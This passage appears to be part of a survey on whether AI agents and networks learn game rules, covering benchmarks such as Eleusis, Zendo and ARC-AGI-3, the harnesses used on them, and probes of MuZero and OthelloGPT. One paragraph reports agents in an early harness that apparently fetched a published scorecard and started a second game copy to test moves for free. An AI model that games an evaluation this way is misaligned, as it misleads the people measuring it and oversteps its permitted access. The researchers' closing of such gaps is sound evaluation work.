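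A player in *FALSIFYBENCH* chooses its own examples, and the successful models were the ones that tried to prove their guesses wrong. Only 24 to 39 per cent of the stronger reasoning models' tests used examples they expected to fit their guess, against 66 to 82 per cent for the non-reasoning models. A model that only reads a transcript can't choose examples, so it can't benefit from this skill. The experiment by Benterki and colleagues described earlier is better evidence for fixed records. Three large 2026 models solved all nine of its game tasks, although they received feedback on failed attempts. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to large current models, but it may still describe small ones.

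#### Eleusis

*Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026), published by Hugging Face in February, tested 15 models on a version of the card game Eleusis. A secret rule decides which cards may follow the ones already accepted. The model holds 12 cards, plays one per turn for up to 30 turns, and sees whether the game accepts each card. It may also guess the rule on any turn. Earlier correct guesses earn more points, and each wrong guess loses two. Each model played three games with each of 26 rules, such as "only red cards" and "alternate between odd and even ranks".

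GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97 per cent of its rounds but came only fifth on points, because it waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right answer before giving it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 14.0 points a round at a high level of reasoning and about 13 at a low one, but the high level used at least ten times as many tokens in most turns.

The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their stated rules were right. When they estimated an 80 per cent chance of being right, the true figure was often closer to 20 per cent. Some also added conditions that the game didn't have. In one round the rule was that ranks come in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated this but added that the suits must alternate between spades and diamonds, a pattern that every accepted card so far had happened to follow. A learner that penalized each extra condition, as minimum description length does,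 would have had a reason to leave this one out.

Rules about uncommon cards were harder for models, as the theory of rare rules predicts. For example, "only aces" is a simpler rule than "only even ranks", but it was harder because it took more evidence to confirm.

#### Zendo

In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), AI agents use pictures of the blocks to play Zendo, the guessing game mentioned earlier. The secret rule might be "an odd number of pieces". An agent starts with one arrangement that fits the rule and one that doesn't. Each turn, it proposes another arrangement and predicts whether it fits. It may guess the rule only after a correct prediction, and if the guess is wrong, the agent gets a counterexample. The game ends after 30 examples.

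| Player | Predictions correct | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that keeps a weighted list of possible rules, with Qwen3.8-27B | 81% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 36% | 34% |
| People (on six of the 28 games) | 54% | 73% |

The best predictor in the table rarely stated the right rule, and the people who usually found the rule predicted little better than chance. This can happen because good experiments tend to be hard to predict, since a player learns little from an arrangement whose outcome they already know. The researchers measured how much each proposed arrangement should narrow down the possible rules. Random arrangements averaged 0.39 bits, while those from the directly prompted model averaged less than 0.2.

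Misread pictures explain part of the failure. When GPT-5.6 Terra received exact written descriptions instead of images, its win rate rose from 34 to 59 per cent. It ran at a low reasoning setting, so it could probably win more often at a higher one. The gap between 59 per cent on Zendo and 97 per cent on Eleusis is also partly due to the rules. Zendo has about $10^{18}$ possible arrangements, and its rules can involve comparisons and positions, such as a pyramid touching an upright piece.

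### Code World Models: rules from English to Python

Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their game programs. Each program must include functions for the legal moves, their effects, the game's endings and payoffs, what each player can see, and the probabilities of chance events such as dice rolls.

The language model gets five recorded games along with the English rules. Whenever its program fails a test built from those games, software sends the model the error message. The model then repairs the program, and this repeats until every test passes or the model has been called 500 times. The main version of the method keeps several programs at once. It usually picks one with a high pass rate to repair next, but sometimes picks one that has had few repairs, so it can abandon a program that repairs have stopped improving.

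A planner called Monte Carlo tree search then uses the finished program to choose moves. Before each move it simulates 1,000 continuations, favouring the moves that have turned out well. In a card game the planner also needs a guess at the hidden cards. For example, if the deck is a jack, a queen and a king, and the player has the king, the opponent must have the jack or the queen. The language model writes a separate function that supplies this guess by picking a possible set of hidden cards consistent with what the player has seen.

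Four of the ten games were new, because a model might have memorized existing games during training. The agent played each game 200 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

| Game | New? | Tests passed on unseen play | Calls to the language model | Games Gemini forfeited (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | no | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Connect Four | no | 100% | 2 | 3 |
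| Generalised tic-tac-toe | yes | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | yes | 100% | 5 | 189 |
| Backgammon | no | 99.9% | 17 | 200 |
| Quadranto | yes | 100% | 6 | 16 |
| Leduc poker | no | 99.8% | 4 | 0 |
| Bargaining | no | 98% | 23 | 1 |
| Hand of War | yes | 98% | 144 | 16 |
| Gin rummy | no | 75% | 500 | 199 |

Lehrach and colleagues report that their agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. In three of the nine, nearly all the agent's wins were forfeits, in which Gemini made an illegal move or failed to produce a valid one. Players had no list of legal moves, and only the agent with a program could compute one. Those wins show that the program helped the agent play legally, but they are little evidence of how good its strategy was.

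In a stricter test, the agent with the learned program played against the same planner using the game's true code. They were about equal at Connect Four and both versions of tic-tac-toe, but the agent lost 92 to 93 per cent of games at backgammon, even though its program had passed 99.9 per cent of its tests. Mistakes too rare to lower that score much may have misled the planner. The method failed at gin rummy, which has several stages of scoring, and the agent forfeited 94 per cent of its games against the true-code planner.

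These results provide little evidence about discovering rules, because the English text already contains them. The language model mainly uses the five recorded games to find errors in its translation. When a 2026 experiment, covered later, left a rule out of the text, the resulting program didn't recover it from play. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, come closer to pure translation because they need no record of the real game. They train a small model to write such programs and check the programs against example games that another language model writes from the English rules.

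### Cogito, Ergo Ludo: starting from an empty list

In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) gave their agent no rules. They told it only which actions it could take and, at the end of each game, whether it had won. The agent uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and keeps two texts in its prompt, one for the rules and one for strategy. Before moving, it predicts in words what its most promising actions would do. It is designed to compare games it won with games it lost and rewrite both texts after every game, but in the experiments it did this once every five games.

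The agent learned Minesweeper on a five-by-five board with three mines. These are some of the rules it wrote, slightly shortened:

| Subject | Learned rule | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A number *n* means that exactly *n* neighbouring cells, including diagonal ones, hold mines | Yes |
| Zeros | Opening a cell with a 0 also opens all its neighbours | Yes |
| Losing | Opening a mine ends the game at once | Yes |
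| Winning | The final board has no unopened cells and no visible mines | No |
| Winning, stated again | The player has opened every safe cell without opening a mine | Yes |

No board can satisfy the first winning rule, because every mine must be either unopened or visible. The agent still followed the second rule when it played. In one example, it correctly predicted that it would win by opening the last safe cell and leaving the three mines covered.

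Its other rule lists contain similar contradictions. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid and must avoid holes, the list describes a hole both as a wall the player can't enter and as a square that loses the game if entered. The agent would avoid holes under either rule, so it has no reason to correct the list when it wins. In Sokoban, the list describes an illegal push both as changing nothing and as losing the game. These lists served the agent well but would mislead a person who wanted to know the rules.

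The agent's win rate peaked at 54 per cent in Minesweeper, 84 per cent in Sokoban and 97 per cent in Frozen Lake. Wang and colleagues point out that the same language model won only 26 per cent of Minesweeper games when it had the true rules. The agent's training also adjusted its weights to reward winning, while the model with the true rules had no such training, so the comparison doesn't show that the learned rules were better.

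Two further experiments isolate the effect of the rule list more clearly. In the first, an agent that trained on Minesweeper without a list hardly improved, and one that wrote its list once and never revised it improved briefly and then got worse. In the second, an agent trained only on Frozen Lake won 47 per cent of its Minesweeper games with its weights fixed, so it could adapt only by rewriting its texts. Some of those wins may have come from strategy advice or from better general reasoning after training, rather than from the rule list.

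The 26 per cent figure also shows that a small model may be unable to use correct rules. *Witness* (2026) tested this directly on eight interactive puzzle games that, like those in ARC-AGI-3, normally come without rules. It compared prompts containing the true rules with prompts containing general advice of the same length. The rules raised the score of Opus-5, a large model, by 34.1 points to 97.8, and that of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B by one point to 10.1. Most of the large model's difficulty was in finding the rules. The smaller model did badly even when given them, so its low score on a game with hidden rules can't show whether it failed to find them.

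### Games remembered from training

Qwen3's training data almost certainly described Minesweeper, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, so the agent that started with an empty list may have recalled some of their rules. But some entries in the learned lists look like guesses. In Frozen Lake, the agent took the letter H, which marks a hole, to mean "hazard", and in Sokoban it called a box, marked B, a "blue token". A model that had simply recognised the games would probably have used the usual words. The agent may still have recalled some rules, since the Sokoban list also describes boxes and goals correctly.

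Inventing new rules reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The ordinary chess rules in the 2025 study include the moves of real bishops, rooks and knights. The researchers shuffled these moves among the pieces, so a model couldn't rely on a piece's name, but it could still look for moves it knew. Familiarity may explain part of the gap between the 90 per cent score on ordinary rules and the much lower scores on planted ones. Louapre found a similar effect in Eleusis. "Only jacks, queens and kings" and "only aces, twos and threes" are equally complex when written as code, but models found the first easier because "face cards" is already a familiar category.

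Once a benchmark's rules are published, later models may also have them in their training data. Louapre's page lists all 26 Eleusis rules, and the 2025 study prints its planted rules in full. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* avoids this problem by keeping the identity of its game secret, but it tests whether models can find the best move in 100 positions, not whether they can learn the rules. Outsiders also can't check a secret test's questions or grading.

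### Grading a rule stated in words

The judge in the 2025 study, GPT-4o, sometimes accepted rules that were only roughly right. It voted three times on each answer, and the majority decided. Jin and colleagues print some of its decisions:

| True rule | Model's rule | GPT-4o's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of squares in a straight line, then one square diagonally | Straight, then one square diagonally | Match |
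| A prime total beats every hand, even three of a kind | A prime total wins | Match |
| A pair of different suits loses | A pair loses | No match |

The first answer leaves out how far the piece may go. The second leaves unclear what happens when a prime total and three of a kind occur together, which is the unusual part of the rule. GPT-4o was strict about the missing condition in the third case, so it also graded inconsistently. It was also one of the eight models tested, and might have favoured answers worded like its own.

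Bertolazzi and colleagues checked how reliable such judges are. In their study, each model refereed its own games, and a person reviewed a sample of its rulings. Most referees were right 85 to 95 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B's rulings on final guesses to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat. Referee errors had no clear effect on which games the players won, but scores are hard to trust when they depend on a judge with a kappa as low as 0.34.

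Louapre instead has a language model translate each guess into code, which a program tests against the true rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game. Each continuation lasts up to 40 turns, and at every turn the program checks whether the guess and the true rule agree about all 52 cards. It makes up to 208,000 comparisons and rejects the guess if it finds a single disagreement. The remaining weak point is the translation, because it has to give any vague wording a precise meaning, which may happen to be the right one.

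The simulations also start from the current position, so a guessed rule can pass even if it differs from the true one. Suppose the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red. Every later card must then be red, so the test accepts "only red cards". Louapre considers this fair to the player, who could never have seen a difference. But in a new game that started with a black card, "only red cards" would be wrong about the very next move.

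*Playing ZendoWorld* compares rules in a formal language instead. It rewrites the guess and the true rule in a standard form and checks whether they are identical. This catches differences that no example in the game has exposed, but it could reject a correct guess if two equivalent rules end up with different standard forms. A language model still has to translate guesses written in English, and when the translation fails, a language model decides whether the rules match.

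## Language-model agents playing games whose rules are not given

In Eleusis and Zendo, players know they are looking for a single rule, and they learn whether each example fits it. Players get much less help in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. They must work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning, and each move they use to find out lowers their score.

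### The games and the score

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few buttons or, in some games, click on a cell. Each game has six to ten levels that share the same basic rules, and later levels add new rules. In LS20, the game with the key and the white plus, the first level only requires the player to turn the key. Level 3 also requires changing its colour, and level 4 its shape. The games involve no chance, so the same moves from the same starting position always have the same result.

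The score compares the agent's moves with those of people playing for the first time. If people typically need $h$ moves to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the level earns

$$\min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right),$$

and an unfinished level earns nothing. An agent that takes twice as many moves as people therefore gets a quarter of the credit. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score can't exceed its weighted share of finished levels, and the average over all games gives a figure between 0 and 100.

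The score counts only moves made in the game. *Memento 3* (2026) notes that an agent can build a model of the game and run it as often as it likes without using any moves. The score therefore rewards long thought and few experiments, and an agent gains nothing by testing a rule it doesn't need to win.

The 25 public games, with 183 levels, are a demonstration set that the Foundation describes as easier than the rest. The Foundation holds back a semi-private set and a fully private one to test agents on games they have never seen. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.8 on the public games and 1.5 on the semi-private ones, using the same standard software for both sets. Models released after March 2026 may also have been trained on the public games.

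### Scores since March 2026

A harness is the software around a language model that controls its observations, tools and memory. ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses, neither of which explains the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the older parts of a long conversation.

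| When (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models available | under 1 | – |
| Mid-year | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| Mid-year | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | – |

Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) gives the March figure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores, which are from semi-private games. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which quotes ARC Prize, and in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

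In September the choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 in the adapted harness with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Many news reports, including one by TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 without mentioning that the two models used different harnesses.

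ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan. The benchmark doesn't require or score such rules. People may also find the shorthand hard to read, since the model invented it for its own use.

### Writing the rules as a program

Rodionov's agent, from May 2026, was an early attempt to raise scores by making a language model write down the rules. The model writes a Python program that predicts how the game will respond, checks it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan before moving. Unlike the agent of Lehrach and colleagues, this agent starts without an English description of the rules. With GPT-5.5, it finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1.

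Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, use the same loop but enforce it more strictly. Twin's program has two functions. One predicts the next grid, and the other decides whether the level is complete:

```
step(grid, action) -> grid
goal_reached(grid) -> bool
```

In FT09, a game with cards made of coloured tiles, the loop works like this:

1. **Act.** The agent starts with a program in which nothing ever changes. It clicks on a tile, and the tile changes colour.
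2. **Replay.** The harness runs the program on every transition recorded so far and compares the predicted grids with the real ones, cell by cell. The program predicted no change, so the harness returns the cells it got wrong.
3. **Repair.** The language model adds a rule that a click switches a tile between two colours. The new program has to reproduce the whole record, so that a repair doesn't break a rule that worked before.
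4. **Plan.** A planner searches inside the program for a short sequence of moves that completes the level. In FT09, the agent has to give each outer tile the colour that the symbol in the middle of the card calls for.
5. **Act and compare.** The agent makes the planned moves one at a time and records a prediction of the whole grid before each. If a single cell turns out differently, the plan stops, the transition joins the record, and the agent goes back to repairing the program.

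Twin's harness blocks every move until the program reproduces the record. Rodionov prompts the model to run these checks, but the model can skip them. Rodionov also has the model regularly replace special cases with general rules, an informal version of the preference for short descriptions.

A program that passes the replay may still be wrong. Lehmann and colleagues give an example from the game TU93, where a bar 64 cells long shrinks as the player uses up a hidden allowance of moves. After one move the bar has 63 cells, which fits any allowance from 43 to 127 because the game rounds to whole cells. After two moves it has 61, which fits any allowance from 43 to 51. The true allowance is 50, but a program that assumed 45 would pass every check up to this point and then mispredict when the player runs out of moves.

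*Memento 3* notes that the record rules out some programs but does not change the relative odds of the rest, so the choice among them depends on the language model's prior over games.

A test of rule learning also has to stop agents from getting the answers elsewhere. In an early version of Rodionov's harness, one agent appears to have downloaded a published scorecard or similar material for its game. Another seems to have started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves without losing points. Rodionov closed these gaps and discarded the results from the old harness.

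### Why the goal is harder to learn than the effects of moves

The agent can test the `step` function on every move, because the game shows the next grid, but it can confirm a goal only when a level ends. Until then, every grid it has seen is an example of a position that doesn't win. An agent on the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game therefore has only negative examples of the game's goal, the opposite of Gold's harder setting, in which learners had only positive examples.

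Twin therefore has to guess the goal. Its planner uses the program to search up to 14 moves ahead for positions that might be progress, such as one where a colour has disappeared, a new colour has appeared or a large part of the screen has changed. The language model turns the most promising position into a candidate goal, and the agent tries to reach it. If the level ends, the candidate passes. If the agent reaches the position and the level doesn't end, the harness excludes that position from then on. If the game departs from the program's prediction on the way, the attempt has tested only `step`, and the candidate remains open.

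The first candidate worked on 156 (87 per cent) of the 179 levels that Twin completed. But a candidate can end a level without being the true goal. In FT09, the agent finished the first level with a `goal_reached` function that only stored a picture of the finished board. When the next level began, the function classified the new, unsolved board as complete. The language model then rewrote the function as a general condition, which the unsolved board did not meet.

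Good knowledge of the moves doesn't help much if the agent can't find the goal. In SP80, Twin's program predicted 92 per cent of the grids correctly, but the agent spent 928 moves on the last level without completing it. Lehmann and colleagues describe a similar failure in SK48, a game with a gripper and coloured blocks. Their agent's program reproduced the observed moves exactly. The agent treated a picture at the edge of the screen as a clue to the goal, and tried arranging the blocks in a horizontal row, then a vertical one, then several variations. The planner could reach each arrangement inside the program, so it produced long plans for reaching the wrong positions. After 314 moves the agent had not completed any level.

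### How much the harness contributes

Skoutnev and colleagues test GPT-5.6 Sol in three setups. It scores 7.8 when it plays directly, 61.1 in the general coding harness Codex, and 93.3 in Twin. The table includes other results for the same model.

| Set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct play, leaderboard | 7.8 |
| Direct play, OpenAI's run on the public games | 13.3 |
| The same, with reasoning kept and history condensed | 38.3 |
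| Codex | 61.1 |
| Twin | 93.3 |
| VISTA | 99.0 |

The score of 13.3 is a fairer starting point than the leaderboard's 7.8, because OpenAI measured it on the same 25 public games used to test Twin. The best-controlled comparison is between 61.1 and 93.3, because Skoutnev and colleagues kept the model, the tools and the connection to the game the same and removed only Twin's own parts. However, they removed the program, the replay check, the search for goals, the planner and the rule about stopping after a wrong prediction all at once, so the 32-point gain can't be attributed to any one of them. The full system also used 2.4 times as many tokens.

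*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a very different harness and does at least as well. It lets the model look at pictures of the game, keep notes in ordinary language and closely inspect any earlier picture. The model does not write a program of the game. With Claude Opus 5, VISTA completed every public game and scored 100.

Han and colleagues also built up their harness one part at a time. Replacing rows of numbers with pictures raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13 to 47, and longer time limits and an unbroken conversation raised it to 66. Notes, with an instruction to build a compact account of the game, added only four points. The store of old pictures then added 24, and a tool for reading exact colours added the last five. In this order, access to earlier observations helped much more than written notes, though the parts might have contributed differently in another order.

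The highest scores also depend on how researchers count attempts. Schema, a system with much the same loop as Twin, has a reported score of 98.98 on the public games. Lehmann and colleagues explain that it first played every game with Claude Opus 4.8, then used Claude Fable 5 to replay the games that had scored under 80, keeping the better result for each. A second attempt can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so the figure isn't comparable with one from a single attempt.

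### Whether the rules need to be a program

Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), from July, separates the parts of his earlier agent. It compares four versions on the public games:

- The text version has to describe the game in ordinary language.
- The program version also has to keep a runnable model of the game.
- The simplification version adds repeated requests to replace special cases with general rules.
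- The verification version adds a fixed format for the program and tools that replay the record through it.

All four could write and run Python, so even the text version could use short programs when it wanted to.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
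| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with verification scored highest every time, though once by less than a point. Requiring a program without the other two parts lowered the score in three of the four rows. A better model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than any of these changes.

Many of the gaps are too small to trust, because Rodionov ran each version once per row and scores on single games varied a lot. In R11L, the verification version scored 5 in one row and between 48 and 100 in the other three. Changing one game's score from 5 to 100 moves the average over 25 games by almost four points, which is more than the gap between text and verification in the last row.

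Rodionov later repeated the comparison of text and verification with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning effort, both versions completed all 183 levels. The text version scored 96.0. The verification version scored 98.8, but its estimated computing cost was more than three times as high. The text version took 10,111 moves, while the human baseline is 17,135. A strong model can evidently win these games efficiently without maintaining a program of them. But the text version still wrote an account of the rules in English, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would do with no written rules.

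Lehmann and colleagues do include that case. Their system, Tycho, lets an agent write a program that represents the game, and they tested four policies for when it should do so. They ran each policy once on the 25 public games, using Claude Opus 4.8. In two of the policies, a second copy of the model, called the builder, writes the program while the first copy plays.

| Who writes the program, and when | Score | Levels completed | Next grid predicted correctly |
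|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1 | 157 | – |
| The player, if it wants to | 85.4 | 162 | 14% |
| The builder, when the player asks | 88.5 | 166 | 16% |
| The builder, automatically after a failed check | 83.1 | 162 | 88% |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but only the third-best score. It was also the most expensive policy, and five of its games ran out of permitted calls to the language model before finishing. The evidence shows that a program can become much more accurate without a matching gain in the score. It doesn't show that accuracy did any harm, because the gap of 5.4 points between the two builder policies is well within what a different selection of games could produce.

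In an updated study, Lehmann and colleagues ran the four policies three times each with four newer models. The agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 games, and every combination of model and policy averaged at least 98.7. The score could no longer separate the policies, so the researchers compared moves and costs. These are the figures for a full run of 25 games with no program and with automatic repair:

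| Model | Moves, no program | Moves, automatic repair | Cost, no program | Cost, automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 | 6,516 | $26 | $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 | 6,277 | $49 | $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 | 7,050 | $142 | $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 | 6,791 | $164 | $449 |

Every model used fewer moves with automatic repair, but cost roughly three to seven times as much to run. Even without repair, agents used less than half as many moves as people. The shortest known route through all 25 games takes 5,499 moves.

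The models also differed in whether they wrote a program. When this was optional, the two GPT models built and used one in every run, while the two Claude models called the builder only once across twelve runs. The Claude models still averaged at least 98.7, so we can't tell from a near-perfect score whether an agent has written its rules as a program, let alone whether those rules are right.

### The right objects and the wrong rule

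The best models now rarely fail on the public games, so weaker ones are more useful for studying how stated rules go wrong. Aioanei and colleagues studied Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model compressed to run on a single graphics processor. They replayed its recorded games using the games' code to see exactly what each move had done.

At the start of level 3 of LS20, in all four recorded plays, the agent named the new tile that changes the key's colour, and in one play it called the tile a "color wheel". In three of the plays, the agent then walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven human players in the comparison stepped on the colour tile first.

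One of those plays also shows a model relying on a rule that its own measurements contradict. The model had printed 17 measurements of the bar that shows how many moves are left. Eight were consistent with each move using up four cells, and three contradicted this. The model put the four-cell rule into its planner and calculated that a 45-move plan would leave eight cells over, but the game ended after 22 moves.

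Aioanei and colleagues then had AI reviewers read 50 plays that had stopped on a level, alongside the games' source code. The model had stated a rule in every play. The reviewers judged that it had properly tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, partly tested it in 25 and not tested it in 14. These counts are uncertain, because a second reading of 32 of the plays found a test in 21, while the first had found one in eight.

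A model that fails a play may still be able to find the rule. The researchers restored the board and the conversation from one point in each of four failed plays and let the model continue ten times from each. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts with no help. Someone who changed the harness and tried again once might therefore credit the change with a success that would have happened anyway. A single wrong statement of a rule is also weak evidence that the model can't find it, because the same model might state the rule correctly on another attempt.

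General advice to check its work didn't help the model much, but telling it the missing fact did. At one point in the game FT09, the model had misread a single cell. Its next step matched that of a successful play in 2 of 32 replies without help, in none of 16 with the general advice, and in 8 of 16 with a note stating the missing fact.

The researchers also tried to train the model to check its stated rules against the record. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 736 replies rewritten to include such a check. On 30 new games, the share of stated rules it checked rose from 18 to 82 per cent, but the number of levels it completed fell from 141 to 55.

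The training also made the typical reply more than three times as long, and each game had a time limit of about 48 minutes, so the fall may have come from slower play. Every training example contained a check, so the model could not learn when to skip one. Twin's harness avoids much of this slowdown because ordinary software does the replaying, and no comparable time limit applies. But neither method ensures that a check is informative. In LS20, a model that tested its account of the white plus by walking to the goal would have confirmed the wrong rule.

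### Testing the rules instead of the score

A high score is indirect evidence that an agent has stated the rules correctly. An agent with badly wrong rules would usually waste moves, but it can recover from its errors, avoid the situations where they matter, or win without using the rules it wrote down. Skoutnev and colleagues tested Twin's finished programs more directly, separately from its play. They returned to positions the agent had visited, tried moves it had never made there, and compared the programs' predictions with the results in the real game.

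The programs had reproduced 99.4 per cent of the recorded transitions. On 20,790 new ones, they predicted the whole grid correctly 70.1 per cent of the time. The results for individual games show how loosely this accuracy is tied to the score:

| Game | Twin's score | Recorded transitions reproduced | New transitions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU93 | 100 | 219 of 219 | 98.8% |
| CD82 | 100 | 87 of 87 | 56.7% |
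| WA30 | 100 | 712 of 713 | 9.9% |
| SP80 | 82.1 | 1,001 of 1,001 | 93.9% |

In WA30, the agent won all nine levels with fewer than half the moves people needed, but the program it wrote mispredicted nine out of ten new transitions. The agent could still win because it stopped each plan at the first wrong prediction, so an error often wasted only one move. In SP80, it learned the effects of moves well but never found the last goal.

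The test can also be too harsh. In CD82, 90 per cent of the wrong cells were in a progress bar at the bottom of the screen, so a person might accept most of that program as a good account of the game. WA30's errors were spread across the playing area. The share of correct grids doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure, so someone has to check which rules produced the errors.

The researchers also tested whether the programs were good enough for planning. For each of 174 levels that the agent had won, they went back to six moves before the end. A search inside the real game found a way to finish 159 of them. The same search inside the program found a plan for 107, but only 82 of those plans worked in the real game.

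Both tests start from positions the agent had reached, so they provide little evidence about rules it never encountered. Stronger evidence would come from running the written rules, without further changes, on new levels, including positions chosen to trigger rules that rarely apply. The goal needs a separate test, with positions that satisfy it and positions that only appear to.

A researcher can check each rule stated in ordinary language against the game's source code. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) does something similar with people who think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, and finds mistakes and gaps in understanding that move counts would not have revealed. In 144 games, the players settled on 15 conclusions that conflicted with how the game worked, and later corrected 11 of them. They also said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation for it.

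## Studies of networks that learned to play: whether the rules are inside them

Whatever a neural network has learned about a game's rules only by learning to play is in its weights. Researchers have to look for it in the network's internal activity because the network, unlike the agents in ARC-AGI-3, produces no written rules to check.

### MuZero

Unlike AlphaZero, its successor MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches ahead in a model that it learns from its own games. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without being told how moves change the position. As Guei, Ju and colleagues explain in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), it combines three networks:

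- The representation network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a move, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are good and how the game will end.

During training, MuZero takes a position from a past game, runs the next few moves through the dynamics network, and compares its predictions with the record. With five moves, it tries to reduce

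$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(\ell^{p}_k+\ell^{v}_k\right)+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\ell^{r}_k,$$

where $\ell^{p}_k$, $\ell^{v}_k$ and $\ell^{r}_k$ are the errors in the predicted choice of move, result and reward after $k$ moves. No term compares the predicted hidden state with the real next board.

The hidden state therefore only has to keep what helps with these three predictions. In Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, a stone that can no longer affect play could vanish from the hidden state without making any prediction worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a model value-equivalent because it preserves the quantities needed for choosing moves but not necessarily the rest of the position. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that, under a modest smoothness assumption, reducing a variant of MuZero's training error brings its model closer to value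 equivalence for the way MuZero plays.

That last condition matters because correct rules hold whoever is playing. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model's predictions became less accurate as the choices it had to evaluate differed more from those MuZero would make. MuZero still plays well because its search favours the moves it would usually make, and the model is more reliable for those moves.

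Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on Gomoku, nine-by-nine Go and three Atari games, adding a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game. In the board games, the decoded pictures were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures became inaccurate sooner, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout.

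The researchers conclude that the dynamics network effectively learns the rules of the board games, but their search trees show that it hasn't learned all of them. In DeepMind's original design, MuZero receives a list of legal moves for the real position but not for the positions it predicts during search. The Gomoku search tree included stones placed on occupied points and moves made after the game was over. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The model still correctly predicted a win for Black, though it hadn't learned that play stops after a win.

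The decoder may also make the model look more faithful than it normally is. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of MuZero, which encouraged the hidden states to preserve the board, and an ordinary MuZero might preserve less of it.

### Reading the board inside OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT, the network trained only on lists of Othello moves, is a simpler case because it doesn't search. A person could state the main rule of Othello in two sentences. A player places a disc on an empty square so that it and another of the player's discs enclose a straight, unbroken line of the opponent's discs. The player then turns over every enclosed disc, in all directions.

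A list of moves such as "D3, C5" doesn't show colours or flipped discs. To know which moves are legal, a player has to work out the board from the whole list. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who introduced OthelloGPT in 2022, wanted to know whether the network also worked out the board. It has about 25 million weights in eight layers. At each move, every layer produces 512 numbers, and the network uses those from the last layer to give each of the 60 playable squares a probability.

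Li and colleagues trained probes on these numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. According to Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares when applied to the trained network and 26.2 per cent when applied to one with random weights.

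These probes were themselves small neural networks, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probes, rather than the network, computed the board state. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it only adds up the 512 numbers with fixed weights. Li and colleagues' linear probes did badly, with errors above 20 per cent.

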